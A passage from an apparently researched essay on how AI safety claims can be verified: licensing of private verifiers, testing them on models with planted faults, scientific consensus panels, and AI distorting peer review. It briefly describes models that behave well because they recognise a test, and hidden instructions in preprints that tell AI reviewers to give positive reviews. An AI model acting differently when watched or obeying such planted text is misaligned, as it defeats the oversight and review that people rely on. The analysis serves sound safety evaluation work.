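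California rejected its version, SB 813, and Connecticut will start a pilot in 2027. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea, according to Weil. The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and verification duties for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law on annual audits among the laws the bill would block. If the federal system then worked badly, developers would have no state auditors to answer to.

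### Would a government that can police verifiers need them?

Weil objects that licensing brings back the problem it is supposed to solve, because officials understand AI less well than developers do. To keep verifiers from being lenient, the government needs a public body that can question their technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. If it had one, Weil writes, "much of the reason to outsource verification at all would fall away".

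One reply is that supervising a process takes less expertise than judging a model. An official with no training in machine learning can find out whether a verifier's staff own shares in the developer, whether the developer refused them any records, and whether the verifier ran all the tests it promised. Similarly, PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without redoing the company's accounts.

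Official checks on verifiers can address laziness and conflicts of interest, but they are less convincing when a verifier diligently runs a bad test. An official who checks only the process might approve a test in which the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, can rely on their profession's agreed methods, but AI safety testing does not yet have any.

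The FRONTIER Act would also require the government to do more than supervise process. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan, including its benchmarks and methods, was adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Revoking a licence or issuing an emergency order could mean deciding that a particular model was too dangerous. Expert panels could advise on licences, but someone in government would have to understand the advice.

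A government overseeing verifiers would need the same kind of experts as they do, but fewer of them. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks for a single risk. If a full assessment covered ten such risks, and five developers each needed two a year, the verifiers would need the equivalent of about 57 full-time staff. The government would need about 11 to re-check a random fifth of the work. It might be able to hire 11 specialists when it could not hire 57, particularly if its salaries were well below those at AI companies.

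Officials can test a verifier on models with planted faults, even if they could not do the verifier's job themselves. Suppose a good verifier finds 90% of such faults, a poor one finds half, and a licence requires finding at least eight out of ten. The good verifier would pass about 93% of the time and the poor one about 5%. Somebody has to make convincing faults, but making a fault is easier than finding an unknown one.

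The regress objection does not defeat licensing, but it does show that a government needs experts of its own to license verifiers. A government that turns to private verifiers because it lacks such experts will not be able to tell good verifiers from bad ones.

### When the paperwork is easy to write

Cheap expert analysis weakens standards most when they mainly check documents. A company applying for ISO 42001 certification has to produce policies, risk registers, impact assessments and minutes of management reviews. A language model can now draft a consistent set of these documents, so the work of preparing them no longer deters careless companies.

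Studies of older standards may therefore make today's certificates look better than they are. OHSAS 18001 was linked to safety partly because careful companies were more likely to apply. That part of the link will weaken if careless companies can apply almost as easily. The rest came from changes employers made, and a company that only files the documents doesn't make those changes.

Auditors can respond by asking for evidence that is harder to fabricate. If an impact assessment found a serious risk, the auditor can ask which release the company delayed or altered because of it, then check the answer against the software's change history and the engineers' accounts. Auditors can also wait until the day of the audit to choose which systems to examine, and watch staff use the controls. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company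 has chosen, partly to keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

Under the FRONTIER Act, would-be verifiers would apply for a licence by submitting a written plan of their methods and their staff's qualifications. An incompetent applicant could use a language model to write an excellent plan. Testing whether applicants can find deliberately planted faults, before they are licensed and at intervals afterwards, would show whether they can do what the plan describes.

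## What scientific consensus can and cannot certify

Planted faults show whether a verifier can find the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. One verifier can't settle alone which dangers deserve a test, or whether the available tests can detect them. These are scientific questions, and governments often put such questions to panels of scientists. Goldman counted agreement among experts as evidence a layperson can use, but the guru's followers in his example also agreed, so it matters how the experts came to agree.

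### Why agreement among scientists is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

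where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%.

The size of the majority also matters. If these judges are equally good at recognising safe and unsafe systems, each vote for "safe" multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A unanimous vote by eleven judges would raise confidence from 80% to 99.7%. A vote of six to five would raise it only to 86%, the same as a single vote for "safe". A panel that publishes its conclusion without the vote count leaves out most of this information.

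Condorcet's result depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that each judge does better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time on a panel of 11 and 2% of the time on a panel of 101. The second is that judges' errors are independent, but scientists who trained together and read the same papers share mistakes, much as AI reviewers do.

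In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, gives a different reason for trusting scientific agreement. She argues that claims earn trust by surviving criticism from a community, and that a diverse community is more likely to notice assumptions that a more uniform one would take for granted. She gives the example of Edward Clarke, a doctor who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's fertility. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine in America, collected evidence against a closely related claim, that women needed rest during menstruation. A profession with more women in it would probably have challenged Clarke's theory more strongly.

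Scientists can each become more accurate by arguing with one another, though they are then no longer independent in Condorcet's sense. If discussion led all eleven judges to a shared opinion that was right 80% of the time, they would do better than the independent judges in the example.

Oreskes's argument holds only if critics can see the evidence and have somewhere to publish, and their colleagues respond to good objections. AI research meets these conditions fairly well for published methods and released models, but badly for unreleased models, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

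### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The best-known consensus body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two international organisations set up in 1988. It does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the member governments chooses among them, looking for a mix of disciplines and regions. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors.

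Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors answered about 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, while the authors attend to stop changes that would misstate the science. This process is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments will find it awkward to reject a sentence they have approved.

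Authors also have to rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Anthropic gave no such scale for its "very low" risk rating.

Even this much review can let a mistake through. The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a campaign group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010, and its main conclusions about warming did not depend on the date. By contrast, one missed fault may be enough to make a certificate for a single AI model false.

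### Two international panels on AI

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and that more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio notes that the advisers gave only technical feedback and that the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore have less control over this text than over an IPCC summary, but they are also less committed to what it says.

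The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the think tank IISD. This brings in expertise, but it also means that one government's testing body helps produce a report that discusses how well testing works.

The report reflects agreement on much that matters for certificates. It recommends layering several safeguards instead of relying on one, and warns that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use. Procedures published by the UK government call for the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The main example of disagreement is loss of human control over AI, which some experts consider implausible and others a serious danger. The report describes this disagreement without trying to settle it.

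The UN's panel is newer and has a broader remit, covering AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour.

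The panel has since issued a preliminary report. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* says the panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel's report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection is fair, since a mandate to be independent does not show that the panel's members are independent. Anthropic's outside evaluators have had to answer similar questions about money, friendships and future access.

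If the two panels agree, that should not count as two independent verdicts, because both summarise largely the same published research and neither can order a developer to open its files.

### How far AI researchers disagree about severe risk

Panels can report agreement only where it exists, and AI researchers don't agree on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated this probability. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

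The answer depends heavily on who is surveyed. Among 59 people who attended a February 2026 meeting for leaders in reducing existential risk, the median was 25%. People who choose to work on a danger presumably tend to think it is large and also know more about it, so neither group's figure is clearly better.

Survey results also depend on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number and still mention disinformation first when asked about worries.

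In another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose from a list of 24 risks the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk, so the experts agreed only slightly more than chance would produce.

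Researchers may be closer to agreement on what to do. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People who put the chance of disaster at 5% and people who put it at 50% can both want to slow down.

### What a panel can add to a certificate

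Scientific consensus doesn't show whether a particular model is safe. A panel reviews published research over months, while a certificate concerns one system at one time. Anthropic has released three versions of Fable since the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. The report publishes shorter updates between editions to keep up, such as one in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). But to certify a model, even a faster panel would need access to the developer's models and records, and it would then be doing the work of an assessor.

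A panel can help readers judge how much a certificate is worth. Suppose the panel reviewed the research and found that one kind of test misses half of unsafe systems because models often recognise the test. Readers who trusted the panel would then know to give a clean result much less weight. The panel could do this without seeing the certified model, and its finding would apply to every certificate based on that kind of test.

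Scientific consensus can also establish which hazards a certificate ought to cover. If scientists agree that models can help novices with dangerous biology, a customer can ask why a certificate doesn't mention biology. A scientific panel is a sensible place to start developing the agreed audit methods that accreditation bodies lack.

### Slow agreement on airborne COVID-19

Official agreement can be wrong when people most need to rely on it. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Its advisers thought the virus spread mainly through large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so they emphasised distancing and handwashing more than ventilation.

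Evidence against this view was already accumulating. Earlier that month, one person with symptoms had attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 52 of the 60 others there probably or certainly caught the disease. Droplets that fall within two metres could not easily explain that many infections. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO acknowledged the possibility within days, but did not clearly describe longer-range airborne spread in its public guidance until 2021.

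The specialists advising the WHO came mostly from hospital infection control, and few studied how small particles move through air. Many relied on a rule that only particles smaller than five micrometres stay airborne, although much larger ones can float for some time. They also required stronger evidence for airborne spread than for droplet spread. Adding experts with the same training would have made the panel more confident without making it more accurate, as in Condorcet's example of judges who do worse than chance.

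AI panels could make a similar mistake. Machine-learning researchers can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but few of them have the laboratory skills to judge whether those answers would help somebody make a virus.

### Manufactured doubt about tobacco

The WHO's critics were right to dissent, but industries sometimes pay for dissent. By 1953, studies of smokers and experiments on mice had linked cigarettes to cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer. They also founded a committee to fund research, much of it on other possible causes of cancer. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy with the sentence "Doubt is our product."

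When the US Surgeon General set up an advisory committee on smoking in 1962, he let the tobacco industry, medical groups and government agencies strike names from the list of candidates. He also left out scientists who had already taken a public position. In 1964 the ten members concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The industry had little basis for calling the selection biased, because it had been able to veto candidates. A panel on AI could be chosen the same way, though a veto might also remove the best-informed critics, since many AI safety researchers have taken public positions.

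Genuine and manufactured dissent can look alike to a layperson at the time. Funding is one clue. Cigarette companies funded the tobacco committee, while the 239 scientists who wrote about COVID-19 had no obvious product to sell. Another clue is what evidence would change the dissenters' minds. The scientists pointed to measurements and outbreaks that others could examine, whereas the tobacco companies kept calling for more research whatever the research found.

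### How AI could fake agreement or controversy

The tobacco companies had to pay scientists for decades to imitate scientific dissent. Language models make this much cheaper. Suppose 95 of the 100 papers on a question support one answer, and somebody adds 60 machine-written papers on the other side. The dissenting share rises from 5% to about 41%, and a journalist who counts papers will report a controversy. The same method could also hide real dissent among favourable papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished prose is already a worse guide to quality than it used to be.

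Models now write some of the peer reviews that should filter out such papers. Detectors make mistakes on single texts, so *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a method for estimating the share of AI text in a large collection. The method compares how often words appear in known human reviews and in AI-written ones, then finds the mixture that best matches the new reviews. Liang and colleagues used this method in 2024 to estimate that AI had written or substantially changed about 11% of the sentences in reviews for that year's ICLR conference. Reviews submitted close to the deadline contained more AI text.

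The use of AI in peer review has grown since then. Pangram, which sells AI detectors, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) cites that analysis and a *Nature* report that more than half of researchers use AI for peer review, often against guidance. The *Nature* figure comes from a survey and includes minor uses such as tidying up the English.

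AI help seems to make reviews more generous. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) discusses a study of ICLR 2024 by Latona and colleagues, which compared pairs of reviews that gave the same paper different scores. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of these pairs. Papers near the acceptance threshold were 4.9 percentage points more likely to get in if they had received an AI-assisted review. Both effects are small, but this leniency could matter more as the share of AI reviews grows.

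Authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions to AI readers, some of which asked for only positive reviews. The instructions were in white or tiny text that a human reviewer would not see, but a model given the file might follow them.

AI can improve reviewing too. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent reviewers suggestions about vague or mistaken comments in their reviews. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. This use may have worked well because the reviewers still had to read the paper and judge it themselves.

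Language models can create an appearance of agreement even when nobody intends it. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the question about human extinction. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Answers from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from older ones. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

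Consensus bodies have some protection against the sheer number of papers, because their authors are supposed to weigh them instead of counting them. But weighing takes time. At ten minutes each, the 78,000 comments on the IPCC's 2021 report would take one person about seven years of full-time work. Anyone who claims relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, and a model could write ten times as many comments in an afternoon. A panel on AI might have to limit the number of comments from each reviewer, or first answer those that cite data somebody can check.

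### Whom the public trusts to judge AI safety

Americans want outsiders to judge AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI.

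Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll in which 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. They were less sure whom to trust about a particular Anthropic model. 30% trusted the US government more to determine whether it was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

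Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that trust in one's own government to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A government-appointed panel may therefore be more persuasive in Singapore than in the United States.

Scientists cannot count on the public's trust either. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that university researchers and international bodies were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. But one in five respondents trusted nobody, as did 35% of those who had never used AI.
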